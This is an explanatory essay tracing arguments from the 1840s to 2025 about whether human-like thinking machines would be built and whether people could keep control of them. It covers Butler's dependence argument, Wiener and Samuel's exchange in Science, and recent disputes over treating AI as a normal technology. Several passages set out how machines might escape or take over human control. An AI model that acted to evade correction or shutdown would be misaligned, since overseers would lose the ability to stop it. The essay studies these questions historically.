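# Machines as Logical and Capable as People: Whether They Would Be Built and Whether People Could Control Them

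## The question and the first people to ask it

A thinking machine is one that does the full range of things people do by reasoning. The phrase was in print by 1847, and it leaves open whether such a machine would be conscious. The debate about such machines began in the 1840s over calculating machines with cranks and cogwheels. It drew on Darwin's theory of evolution in the 1860s and reached roughly its present form between 1950 and 1970, once engineers had working electronic computers. People debating the subject today rarely look back further than those computers, as *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) points out, although within a decade of *On the Origin of Species* (1859) people were discussing machines that reproduce and evolve.

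The early writers ran three questions together:

1. Can a machine reason as well as a person?
2. Would people build such a machine?
3. Would it stay under human control, meaning that people could set what it aims at, follow what it is doing, and correct or stop it in time?

A magazine writer of 1873 gives a good example of how people slide from one question to another. American Heritage's *1873 One Hundred And Twenty-five Years Ago* (1998) reprints parts of his article in *Harper's Weekly*, which recalled an interview with Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed calculating engines and had recently died. Babbage believed that machines might perform the most complex processes of mathematics and find perfect play at chess. The interviewer asked why machines that surpass people in one department should not surpass them in others, and then wondered whether machines would end up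 employing people, or "mannery" as he put it. He moved from skill at chess to skill at everything, and then to command over people, without asking whether such machines would be built. That omission is odd in an article about Babbage, who never built his most ambitious design.

So even if such a machine is possible, people may not build it. They may lack the money, which was largely Babbage's obstacle, or they may refuse, like the people in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose country long ago destroyed most of its machines. If they do build one, they may still be unable to control it. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good predicted that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic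 Discipline*, 2023).

People could lose control even of machines that cannot reason. Butler was thinking of steam engines, and he worried that people would come to need them too much to give them up. Proving that no machine can think would therefore not show that people will stay in charge. The two questions are related, because a more capable machine is worth more to whoever builds it and is probably harder to stop, but each needs its own argument.

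### Who asked, and about which machine

| Date | Writer | Machine in view | Position, in a clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | Ada Lovelace, English mathematician, in notes to a paper she translated | Babbage's planned Analytical Engine | A machine originates nothing |
| 1847 | R. Thornton, editor of a Michigan church paper | A hand-cranked calculating machine | Machines might mend their own defects and then out-think people |
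| 1863 | Samuel Butler, English writer, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand | Steam engines and clocks | People will depend on machines and end by serving them |
| 1870 | William Stanley Jevons, English economist and logician | His own logic machine | Mechanism can do the work of deduction |
| 1920 | Karel Čapek, Czech playwright, in *R.U.R.* | Artificial workers | Workers made to serve people replace them |
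| 1950 and 1951 | Alan Turing, English mathematician | The first stored-program computers | Machines could come to think, and at some stage to take control |
| 1959 to 1970 | I. J. Good | A machine nobody had built | A machine that designs better machines would leave people far behind |
| 1960 | Norbert Wiener, American mathematician, and Arthur Samuel, American computer scientist, in *Science* | Samuel's checkers program | Wiener: a machine may act on the wrong purpose too fast for people to step in. Samuel: a machine only carries out its makers' intentions |

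Thornton's remark is the least known of these. It appeared in a paper called *The Primitive Expounder*, under the exclamation "A Thinking Machine!", in a piece that mostly repeats a report from another paper, the *Common School Advocate*. The *Advocate*'s editor had stopped for a night on the way to Cincinnati and met a man showing a calculator. Turning the machinery produced correct sums, differences, products and quotients, and the man promised fractions and higher mathematics too. The editor feared that pupils with a crank to turn would never learn to calculate. Thornton added that such machines, once perfected, might "think of a plan to remedy all their own defects" and go on to ideas "beyond the ken of mortal mind".

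Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* credits the words to Thornton but names the periodical *The Expounder of Primitive Christianity*. Both names belong to one paper, since the library record for *Expounder of primitive christianity*, published at Ann Arbor in 1848, lists *The Primitive Expounder* as the earlier title. It was an organ of the Universalist Church, according to the description of *Some Michigan vital records, arranged by counties* (2004), a genealogical database compiled from it. Nothing suggests that Thornton knew how the calculator worked, and nothing in a device for long division could have led to self-repair. Still, he described the order of events that Good later argued for in earnest, in which the machine first improves itself and then surpasses people.

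Jevons built a machine that could reason, in a narrow sense. He showed it to the Royal Society. It was about the size of a small upright piano, with keys for terms and for the connecting words of logic, and it worked by elimination. For example, anything in the world either is or is not iron, metal and element, which gives eight combinations. The premise "all iron is metal" removes the two combinations in which something is iron but not metal. The premise "all metal is element" removes the two in which something is metal but not element. Only one of the four remaining combinations includes iron, and in that one iron is an element, so the user gets the conclusion without having to infer it.

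Jevons's actual machine handled four terms, which give sixteen combinations. Each added term doubles the number of combinations, so ten terms would give 1,024, and there are soon too many for rods and levers to handle. Jevons had shown that a machine could perform valid deduction without understanding, although deduction had for centuries been the model of what separates people from mechanisms. The machine did not choose its premises or decide what to do with the result, so nobody had reason to worry about controlling it.

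### Programs and the universal computer

Jevons's machine can do only one job because of how its parts are built. A program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out, and people can replace it with another list without rebuilding the machine. Babbage planned to feed his Analytical Engine instructions on punched cards, and Lovelace's notes of 1843 include a table of the steps the Engine would have followed to compute a series of numbers important in algebra.

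A century later, the idea had been built in hardware, and British computing pioneers explained it to a general audience in radio talks that Jones (2004) summarises in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist, described a general-purpose machine as one that performs many different kinds of calculation when people supply it with different schedules of instructions. The Manchester mathematician Max Newman asked why this should save any labour. If a job of 100,000 operations needed 100,000 instructions, whoever wrote them might as well do the sums. The machine saves labour by repeating instructions. One instruction can send it back to an earlier line, and a conditional instruction ends the loop. For example, the machine carries on if line 27 holds zero, and otherwise returns to line 12. Newman warned his listeners against picturing a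 machine that reads the instruction and makes up its mind. He said it "obeys" as a train obeys the points on a railway line.

These computers also kept their instructions in the same memory and the same form as their numbers. A stored-program computer can therefore do arithmetic on its own instructions and change them as it runs.

Turing had worked out in 1936, before any such machine existed, why one computer is enough for every procedure. He started from a clerk calculating with pencil and paper. At each step, however long the calculation, the clerk looks at a symbol, perhaps replaces it, moves to a neighbouring place, and remembers what stage the work has reached. A finite table of rules can describe all these steps. One rule might be that on reading a 1 at stage 3, the clerk writes a 0, moves one place right and goes to stage 5. A machine that follows such a table can do only that clerk's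 calculation.

But a table of rules is itself a string of symbols, so a machine can read it. Turing designed a machine whose own fixed rules make it find the current stage and symbol in a table written on its tape, do what that row prescribes, and repeat. This machine is a universal computer, which can multiply or play chess if given the right table. In his 1951 talk, Turing said only that a digital computer can replace any rival design of calculating machine, not a bulldozer or a telescope.

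Universality assumes enough memory and time. The claim that every procedure people can write down fits Turing's form is a thesis and not a theorem, although every serious alternative definition has turned out to cover the same procedures. Turing also proved, in the same paper, that no general procedure exists for some well-defined problems. Universality does not show that human reasoning is a procedure. In 1951 Turing argued only that if brains are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. He did not know how to write the program, and Burden and colleagues quote his 1950 admission that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature".

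He was also far ahead of the available equipment. Maurice Wilkes, who ran the Cambridge computer, told the same radio audience that they could count the electronic digital machines then in operation on the fingers of one hand, and that nobody had yet programmed one to play bridge. Wilkes's machine had 3,000 valves, and Jones notes that in its early days it typically ran for only minutes between failures.

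### Machines that learn

Turing guessed that people would get such a program through a process that resembled teaching. A learning machine is one whose behaviour comes from experience as well as from instructions written in advance.

The idea is older than the computer. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about evolving machines, describes "Ye Machine", a paper written around 1867 by Alfred Marshall, who later helped found neoclassical economics. Marshall imagined a device full of wheels. Whenever two wheels turned together, the machine would join them with a loose band, and each repetition would tighten the band until turning one wheel reliably turned the other. The machine's history would determine which wheels became connected, without anyone choosing them. He then added a way to learn from good and bad results, and a second layer of circuitry for reasoning about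 future events.

Samuel's checkers program put something comparable to work. It gave every position on the board a score, a weighted sum of features such as control of the centre and the number of moves available:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each *x* measures a feature and each *w* is the weight given to that feature. The program compared the score of the present position with the score it obtained by looking several moves ahead, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. It therefore arrived at its weights through play instead of using fixed ones chosen by Samuel.

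The distinction between machines with fixed rules and machines that learn is less sharp than it looks, because Samuel wrote the rule for adjusting the weights, and that rule stayed fixed. Hartree made the same point about programs that alter their own instructions, which work only if someone has thought out the alterations in detail beforehand. But while a patient reader can work out everything a machine with fixed rules will do from its program, with a learning machine the reader also has to know its history. That makes it harder to follow what the machine is doing, which is part of human control.

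### What "human-like" meant, and who was joking

These writers had different likenesses in mind. Čapek's robots are the only machines in the table shaped like people. His characters manufacture them from artificial living matter as cheap labour, and the word "robot" comes from the Czech for forced labour. Jevons compared machines with people only in deductive reasoning. Butler argued that machines were gaining a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would serve them as intellect serves people, and that machinery already helped to produce more machinery. He was not concerned with shape or logic. Turing deliberately excluded the body. In his test, an examiner exchanges typewritten questions and answers with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, so voice and appearance cannot affect the result. Samuel's and Wiener's arguments required only a machine that performs one task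 well, whereas Good's required one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

Two people can therefore agree about what machines can do but, using different standards, disagree about whether they have become human-like. By 1960 a checkers program met the standard of doing a person's task, but it was nowhere near meeting Good's. The ability to do people's work is probably the standard that bears most directly on who is in charge, since people hand work over to machines that can do it, whether or not the machines reason as people do.

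Much of the debate before Turing was satire or fiction, and readers have disagreed about how to interpret it. Butler's 1863 letter, signed "Cellarius", ends by urging people to destroy every machine. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about danger from AI, reads this as a sincere recommendation to give up machine technology. That reading is doubtful, because Butler adds that if people find the destruction impossible, their servitude has already begun, which makes more sense as a rhetorical trap than as a policy. Two years later he published a piece that treats machines as extra limbs of the human body, and so not as a rival species. Commentators still disagree about whether Butler meant the 1863 letter to support Darwin or to criticise him. When reviewers of *Erewhon* took its chapters on machines as an attempt to make Darwin look absurd, Butler denied it in the preface to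 the second edition.

A chapter of George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879) poses a similar difficulty. Its gloomy narrator predicts that unconscious machines will repair and reproduce themselves and put even the cleverest people out of work. His cheerful friend disagrees, and neither necessarily speaks for Eliot. These works are therefore poor evidence of what their writers expected to happen, but their arguments are no worse for that, since a reader can test the steps of a satire like those of any other text. Marshall, however, was plainly serious, and his design was the most detailed of the period. He read it to a small discussion club in Cambridge, and it did not reach the scientific literature until 1994.

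## The view that machines do only what they are told

Ada Lovelace gave this view its classic wording in 1843, in Note G, the last of her notes on the Analytical Engine. She opened the note by warning against exaggerating the Engine's powers, because people first overrate a remarkable new thing and then undervalue it when they discover their mistake. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her view, it could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate a mathematical truth.

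Lovelace thought people had to supply the Engine's method but did not have to know its answers in advance. In Note F she remarked that the Engine could work out a formula nobody had worked out before, as long as somebody knew which operations to perform. Her example was the motion of the Moon. Three astronomers had calculated about 295 of the numbers that describe disturbances in the Moon's path, and their results agreed exactly on only 101 of them. For 14, they disagreed about whether the number was positive or negative. The Engine would have removed the errors of arithmetic and produced values that nobody had.

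The American philosopher C. S. Peirce thought that a machine's lack of originality was a good thing. His *Logical Machines* (1887) examines Jevons's machine and a better one by the American logician Allan Marquand, and explains how such machines reason. The builder makes event B follow whenever event A occurs, and C follow whenever B occurs. C then follows A, although nobody connected the two directly. In this sense every machine reasons, because the relations between its parts involve further relations that its maker did not expressly intend.

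But Peirce also held that every machine is "destitute of all originality, of all initiative", unable to find its own problems or choose between possible procedures. His example was a theorem about ten lines in a plane, which takes seventy or eighty very simple steps to derive from a few premises. He asked how a machine could find its way through so many steps. Even if one did, it would still do only the special kind of thing its maker designed it for. Peirce denied that this is a defect, since "we do not want it to do its own business, but ours". He thought that balloons are troublesome because they have too much initiative, and that a house-builder does not want an original journeyman either.

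This is probably the best argument for expecting machines to stay under human control however able they become. A machine with no problems of its own has no aims that could conflict with its makers' aims. Greater ability makes it better at the work they give it, but does not give it aims of its own. If it does harm, somebody gave it a harmful task or described the task badly, and the remedy is to correct the instructions. The argument does not assume that machines are stupid, so progress in their abilities does not refute it.

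This view assumes that people will go on supplying the initiative, but they can save work by letting machines choose their own procedures. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), explained that programmers had to specify every method in minute and exact detail, which was slow and costly, and that machines that learn from experience should eventually make much of this effort unnecessary. People can still choose the problem, as Peirce wanted, while letting the machine choose how to solve it.

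### Turing's reply to Lovelace

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing pointed out that Lovelace's sentence about orders does not contain the word "only", which people add when they repeat it. Without that word, the sentence describes what the Engine could do without setting a limit, though her remark about originating does set one. Following Hartree, Turing replied to that remark that she had no evidence of machines that could think for themselves, which is different from having evidence that none could exist. He added that the Engine was a universal computer, so if any digital machine can think for itself, the Engine could have imitated it, given enough storage and speed.

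A universal machine is also free of the second limit that Peirce had found in machines, that each can do only the one thing its maker designed it to do. Universality does not show that any machine has originality, so Turing asked what people mean when they deny that machines have it. They may mean that a machine never does anything really new, and Turing replied that nobody can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by a teacher. Or they may mean that a machine can never take people by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had calculated in a hurry what they would do.

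Turing's hasty arithmetic is weak evidence about machines. His diagnosis of the mistake is better, which is that people assume anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences at once. The rules of chess determine whether White can always force a win, but nobody who has learned them knows the answer.

Turing gave another example in answer to a different objection. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from its earlier ones. The example shows how little a person learns about a program by watching it, which matters to anyone who uses a machine that somebody else programmed. It does not show that programmers are ignorant of what their programs will do, because Turing had written this one and could have worked out every reply by hand.

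Learning machines extend this ignorance from the user to the maker. Turing wrote that people who use a machine for ordinary calculation try to keep a clear mental picture of its state at each moment. The teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside, though still able to some extent to predict its behaviour. Turing also expected machines to observe the results of their own behaviour and modify their programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. Peirce, in the undated manuscript *Reasoning and Instinct*, had denied that logical machines strictly reason, on the ground that they cannot criticise themselves or correct defects that crop up.

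### How Samuel's program came to beat him

Samuel's checkers program was the first widely known machine to fit Turing's description. He had a playing program running on an IBM computer in 1952 and a learning one in 1955, which he demonstrated on television the next year. No computer could search every continuation of a game, which would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, so the program looked ahead a few moves, usually at least three, and scored the positions it reached. It then worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that left the machine with the lowest score.

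To improve the scoring, Samuel had the program act as two players, Alpha and Beta. Each scored board positions using 16 weighted features from a list of 38. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game, while Alpha revised its weights as it played. If looking ahead gave Alpha a higher score than the one it had saved at its previous move, the old score had been too low, so features that had counted in Alpha's favour needed more weight and those that had counted against it needed less. If the new score was lower, the reverse held. Alpha kept a running record of how well each feature agreed with these corrections and set the weights from that record.

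The program moved any feature that repeatedly came last in the record to the bottom of a reserve list and replaced it with another. If Alpha won the game, Beta adopted its weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, to move it away from a poor set of weights that small changes could not improve.

Samuel fixed one term of the score himself, the advantage in pieces, and described it as in effect one of the instructions that define the machine's task. If its sign were reversed, the program would play to give its pieces away, and learning would only make it better at doing so.

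In the first series of 28 games, Alpha played extremely badly at first. Fairly good amateurs who played it between the fifteenth and twenty-first games called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end people rated it a better-than-average player. Its learning was erratic. For example, bad play by an opponent often led the program to change sound weights. After 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. In a second series, with a revised procedure, learning was steadier.

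Samuel did not simply transfer his own knowledge of the game to the program. He tried to program some of the concepts that expert players seem to use, but he could not define them. He found some of the useful features more or less by accident.

According to his abstract, a computer could learn to play better than the author of its program in "8 or 10 hours" of machine playing time, given the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features without their proper weights. Wiener put the figure at 10 to 20 hours. By either estimate, the program overtook its author in less than a day of play, and the difference does not affect the dispute that followed. A later version also won one game against a strong American player.

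### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) used the checkers program to argue against the popular belief that machines cannot be original. He quoted the saying that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it", and observed that people often take this to mean that a machine must stay subject to its makers, who can interfere at any time. On that basis they had dismissed Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

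He then distinguished game-playing machines whose weights never change from those that adjust their weights in light of past games. An opponent can find a trick that beats the first kind and use it again. The second kind plays less rigidly, so the old trick may fail. Wiener granted that the features such a machine can consider are fixed, but he found originality in its tactics, which may be quite unforeseen, and in the weights it settles on. Since it could also beat the person who programmed it, he concluded that it definitely escapes from the "completely effective control" of its maker.

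That conclusion is too quick, because a person can lose to a machine at checkers and still control it. Samuel could return the program to an earlier condition by hand without having to beat it, though he could no longer say what it would do next and why. Wiener's word "completely" allows for this, but a reader could easily miss it. Wiener also conceded that people can probably understand any machine they build sooner or later. He feared they would understand it too late, which is a concern about speed more than originality.

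Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the extracts that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and "does not possess a will". He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what has been put into a machine comes out. Its apparent intentions are those its programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones it derives from these by rules the programmer also specified. In his view, anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as the machine's.

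The word "subsidiary" can cover intentions that the programmer does not share. Samuel told the program to win and to value pieces. He gave it a list of features and a rule for weighing them, but he did not tell it how much each was worth. If Alpha came to give heavy weight to a feature that Samuel thought unimportant, he could trace that apparent intention to his instructions, even though it went against his judgment as a player.

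Samuel's choice between magic and mechanism would not have troubled everyone either. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* article, reported that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, regarded people as no more or less determinate than computers. On this view, genes program people at birth, and what people become depends on how they absorb their experiences. If having a program and a history ruled out originality, people would have none. Simon elsewhere agreed that computers can do only what people program them to do, but denied that the usual conclusions follow. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, in his essay *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines* from the early 1960s, proposed treating intelligence as a continuum that includes both people and machines. On that approach, originality can also come in degrees, and the checkers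 program could have a little of it without having a will.

Samuel did not change his mind. In an academic journal article, *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later he told Burck that programs would modify their own rules, and the way they modify them, and would instruct one machine to design and build a more powerful one. But he said none of this would happen until people had shown the machines how to proceed, which would require still greater human understanding, so people would remain on top.

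He acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acts independently of people. He thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck also cited other people's estimate that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But at those prices, the article's own figures of 10 billion cells averaging 100 connections each give a total of roughly $10 billion.

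The exception matters more now than it did then. Samuel distinguished two ways to make a machine learn. The first starts with a network of randomly connected switches and trains it by reward and punishment, which could lead to general-purpose learning machines. The second, which he used because it was practical at the time, starts with a highly organised design that can learn only specific things. Today's leading AI systems descend from the first approach. Their makers write the training procedure, but they do not supply a list of 38 features, and the machine can learn a task without anyone first understanding how to do it. That removes the main support for Samuel's claim that people must understand intelligence better before they can build more of it.

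### What the slogan does and does not imply

People who repeat that a machine does only what its makers tell it to do may be making any of these claims:

- The machine's output follows from its program and its data.
- The programmer can foresee that output.
- People can stop the machine before the output does harm.

Samuel argued that what a computer does follows from its program and data, and he was right. This is true of every digital computer that is working properly, including one that uses random numbers, if those numbers count as data. But because it is true of all of them, we cannot use it to tell a safe machine from a dangerous one. If a program took control of a country's power stations, that would also follow from its code and data.

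Programmers cannot always foresee what a machine will do with their instructions. Some of the data arrives only after the programmer has finished, as an opponent's moves do in checkers. Even with all the data, working out the consequences may take as much labour as the machine itself performs, as Lovelace's lunar example shows. Foresight also has a mathematical limit, because Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print a given symbol. Suppose a checking program always answered this correctly for the symbol 0. A programmer could then write a program that applies the checker to its own text and does the opposite. It prints a 0 if the checker predicts that it never will, and prints nothing if the checker predicts a 0. The checker is wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

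Turing's result concerns all programs at once, but people can still prove things about a particular program. Samuel could not foresee his program's moves, but he could be confident that they would be legal moves in checkers, which was enough to make that program safe.

Being able to stop a machine is also separate from being able to predict what it will do. A time bomb follows its mechanism exactly, and its maker can know the second it will explode and still be unable to prevent the explosion. A machine that chooses its moves by throwing dice is unpredictable, but it stops when somebody pulls out the plug. To stop a machine, people need to notice that something is wrong, reach the switch in time and be willing to use it, whether or not the machine's intentions derive from theirs.

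The checkers program was easy to stop. It reported its moves on console lights and a printer, at roughly 30 seconds a move, and could affect nothing else. People controlled it largely because they had connected it to so little. Wiener's argument was about machines with wider connections, such as one that decides when to launch weapons, and the checkers program is weak evidence for either side about those machines.

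Samuel's exception for malfunctions also leaves out programming errors, the most common way programs go wrong. During part of his second series of games, a programming error disabled the procedure by which Beta adopted Alpha's weights. The computer carried out its instructions correctly, but they were not the ones Samuel meant to give. Turing had drawn the same distinction in 1950 between errors of functioning, in which a machine departs from its design, and errors of conclusion, which a machine can make even when it is working properly.

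Samuel's position is stronger as a view about responsibility. In comments on an early paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's later fears "almost paranoid" and objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings". He agreed with Wiener's statement from around 1952 that the dangers of machines come from human stupidity and shortcomings, not from any independent will. The checkers program is consistent with that view. But people may be fully responsible for a machine they no longer control, just as a driver who neglects the brakes is to blame for the crash despite being unable to stop the car.

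### Control through institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend the best-known current form of the view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and compare it to electricity and the internet. They base their case on how organisations adopt technology, whereas Samuel based his on what a program is.

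Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new methods spread slowly because firms have to turn them into products, test them, satisfy regulators and reorganise work around them. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric power. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as it has been with self-driving cars. A system will have to prove reliable in less consequential decisions before an organisation trusts it with consequential ones, so one that carries out its orders in a disastrously literal way should fail early, when failure does less harm. Organisations can also control a system without having a person approve every action, by restricting its access to what its task needs, monitoring and auditing it, and installing automatic cut-outs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision to make up more and more of people's work.

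This version no longer claims that programmers can foresee what a machine will do, only that people can correct or stop it, so it is much harder to refute with examples of surprising behaviour. Critics have instead attacked its assumptions about institutions. Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people in medicine, law and programming had taken up chatbots quickly, often without waiting for their institutions. They also doubted that safeguards that work on weaker systems would hold against machines far more capable than their supervisors.

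Later in 2025, members of the two camps published a statement of what they agreed on. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until what they called strong AGI arrived, which is roughly a thinking machine in the sense used here. They also agreed that such a machine would not be a normal technology if people built and deployed it in the near future. On that reading, *AI as Normal Technology* is mainly a forecast that such machines are not close, and it gives less assurance about who would be in charge of one.

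The argument from gradual testing also assumes that a machine will behave the same way in major tasks as in minor ones. Peirce and Samuel could take that for granted, since nothing would lead a machine without initiative to behave differently when more is at stake. For a learning machine, people have to establish it by experiment. Restricting what a system can reach, which is the same protection Samuel had, does not depend on that assumption. But it makes the system less useful, so an organisation that wants more work from the system always has a reason to relax the restriction.

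## The view that people lose control by coming to depend on machines

Samuel Butler thought that reasons of this kind, each sensible to the person who acts on it, would be enough to put machines in charge. Peirce and Samuel expected machines to stay under control because machines have no aims of their own. Butler's argument works even if they were right about that. He made it in a letter to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, which printed it on 13 June 1863. Without its jokes, the argument of Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* goes like this:

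1. Machines improve much faster than plants and animals. Butler compared the lever, which he took to be the ancestor of all machinery, with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship.
2. Human choice does for machines what natural selection does for living things. People keep and copy the machines that serve them best and stop making the rest.
3. People gain from each improvement, so they go on making improvements.
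4. More and more people spend their lives tending machines or developing them.
5. In the end people cannot do without machines, which then hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants".

Butler illustrated human choice with watches, which he thought might one day replace clocks entirely, leaving clocks as extinct as the dinosaurs. He also found a useless leftover organ in the tobacco pipe. Pipes once had a broad foot under the bowl to keep the heat off the table, and by his time it had shrunk to a small knob. He thought such leftovers were rarer in machines than in animals because people discard what they do not need faster than nature does, which would also help to explain why machines improve so quickly.

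People could lose control in this way even if no machine rebelled or wanted anything. A design that sells well will have successors whether or not the machines want to survive. Choosing machines for their usefulness tends to exclude disobedient ones, since few people would buy them. But more useful machines are also harder to give up, so people unintentionally choose the ones they will depend on most.

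Butler expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He did not expect machines to be cruel, and thought people would probably be better off than in their "present wild state". Machines could not eat people as people eat sheep, and would need them for fuel, repairs and the production of new machines. He argued that if all the animals in Britain died and the country lost contact with others, many people would die, and that machines would be at least as badly off without people.

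This forecast of kindness depends on machines needing people, and Butler saw that the need might not last. He wrote that new machines would always be made by people, but a few lines later he allowed that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs, since people have an interest in giving them some. If that happened, nothing in his argument would protect people. The later history of the horse is also discouraging. Farmers and carriers looked after their horses while they needed them, but the number of working horses collapsed once tractors and lorries could do the work.

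### "The Book of the Machines"

Butler expanded the letter into an 1865 essay, "The Mechanical Creation", and then into three chapters of *Erewhon* (1872). In the novel, these chapters are "The Book of the Machines", a treatise by the scholar who persuaded his country to ban most machines.

The treatise deals better with reproduction. In 1863 Butler had joked about a fertile union between two steam engines in the remote future. The scholar replies that no machine needs to produce a copy of itself. Red clover cannot reproduce without bumblebees, yet nobody concludes that it has no reproductive system. Most ants in a colony never breed. As *Babbage Meets Darwin* explains, Butler likened a complicated machine to "a city or society" and pointed out that other machines had already produced most of the machines in use. On this account, industry as a whole reproduces, and people take part as bees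 do in the reproduction of clover. Their part can therefore shrink gradually as machines take over one task after another, even if nobody invents a machine that copies itself.

The scholar also argues that machines might become conscious. He thinks their having little or no consciousness now doesn't rule this out, because a mollusc has little too, and machines have changed more in a thousand years than animals did in millions. He gives the example of a potato in a dark cellar that sends its shoots towards the light. If the potato has some low form of consciousness, a steam engine may have some as well. If it has none, then conscious beings have descended from things without consciousness, and this could happen again. The argument shows at most that conscious machines are possible, and gives no idea of when to expect them.

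The scholar's case about control does not depend on it. He expects the change to be too gradual to suddenly offend people's sense of what is due to them, and he expects no clash of desires that would lead people and machines to fight. He observes that steam power has allowed the population to grow. If people suddenly gave it up, they would not return to their earlier condition, because there would be far more of them to feed. If they lost every tool and the knowledge of how to make tools, he thinks they would be extinct in six weeks. He therefore proposes to destroy only the machines that people can spare, whereas the letter of 1863 proposed to destroy them all.

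He also fills a gap in the earlier argument, which did not explain how improvements that each benefit people could add up to a loss. The scholar argues that those who use the best machines thrive and those who neglect them fall behind, so each person has to keep up whether or not people as a whole benefit. A factory owner who dislikes the new looms still has to buy them if his competitors do. *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes this process as evolution driven by the market, in which machines live on people as parasites do. In the scholar's words, machines have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests".

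### The reply that machines are limbs

Butler argued the opposing case himself in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly "drunken night thoughts"), published in *The Press* on 29 July 1865 and reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces* (Butler, 1914). He described machines as additions to the human body and called it a mistake to treat them as living things and expect them to triumph over mankind. In his account, apes that carried sticks gained longer arms and, over a very long time, came to walk upright. People have been adding limbs ever since. A notebook holds part of a person's memory, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. Bees, he wrote, have a high civilisation but hardly change, because they have no hands with which to add to their bodies.

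A second scholar in *Erewhon* takes the same view and argues against banning machines. If he is right, dependence on machines is harmless, just as people depend on their legs without being controlled by them.

The comparison with a leg suits a spade or a bicycle, which does nothing until somebody uses it. It is less convincing for a machine that chooses its own procedures, as Samuel's checkers program did, because a person directs a leg but only gives such a machine a task. Using such a machine is more like having a servant, and people can lose control of a household to servants who know how everything works.

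Butler also noticed that the rich have more of these mechanical limbs than the poor. A rich man can attach part of a steamship to himself and travel to England whenever he likes. Butler thought this difference greater than any between the races of mankind, and called the Rothschilds, the banking family, the most astonishing organisms the world had seen. So even if machines never rule anyone, the people who own them may come to rule those who do not. Butler added that tools shape their users, who are "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship". The second scholar worries that machines, by making weak and strong people equally capable, might remove the pressure that keeps human bodies fit, until the body is a mere leftover like the knob on the pipe.

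### How far Butler was joking

In a letter to Darwin on 11 May 1872, weeks after the novel came out, Butler called the theory that machines are about to supplant the human race "obviously absurd". He wrote that he had first developed it "for mere fun" and had put it in the novel to show how plausible an ingenious writer can make an absurd claim. His real target was "Butler's analogy", which an editorial note to the letter identifies as *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by Joseph Butler, no relation. Joseph Butler compared the principles of divine government in the Bible with those visible in nature to support the view that God created both. Samuel Butler told Darwin that he had concealed the target partly because the novel already contained as much heresy as it could bear.

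This is strong evidence about what Butler meant, though he had a motive to play up the joke, because he admired Darwin and reviewers had accused him of laughing at Darwin's theory. He also kept returning to the idea. In his 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, he recalled rewriting and enlarging the 1863 letter twice before it reached its form in the novel. According to *darwin among the machines*, a page on the artist Joost Rekveld's website, the American critic Lewis Mumford took a middle position, thinking that everything except the call to destroy all machines should be taken at face value.

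The idea Butler called absurd, that machines will develop into a higher kind of life and replace people, rests on an analogy with evolution. The analogy is weak because machines inherit nothing unless a designer copies it. The argument about dependence doesn't need this analogy, because a country that uses steam to feed itself cannot easily stop using it, whether or not engines are alive.

### Čapek's robots

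Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) has the same argument, with human-like workers in place of steam engines. The details here come from the English version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923). According to *RUR*, an online introduction to the play, Selver merged two Robot characters and toned down the ending, so the English version is not an exact guide to the Czech.

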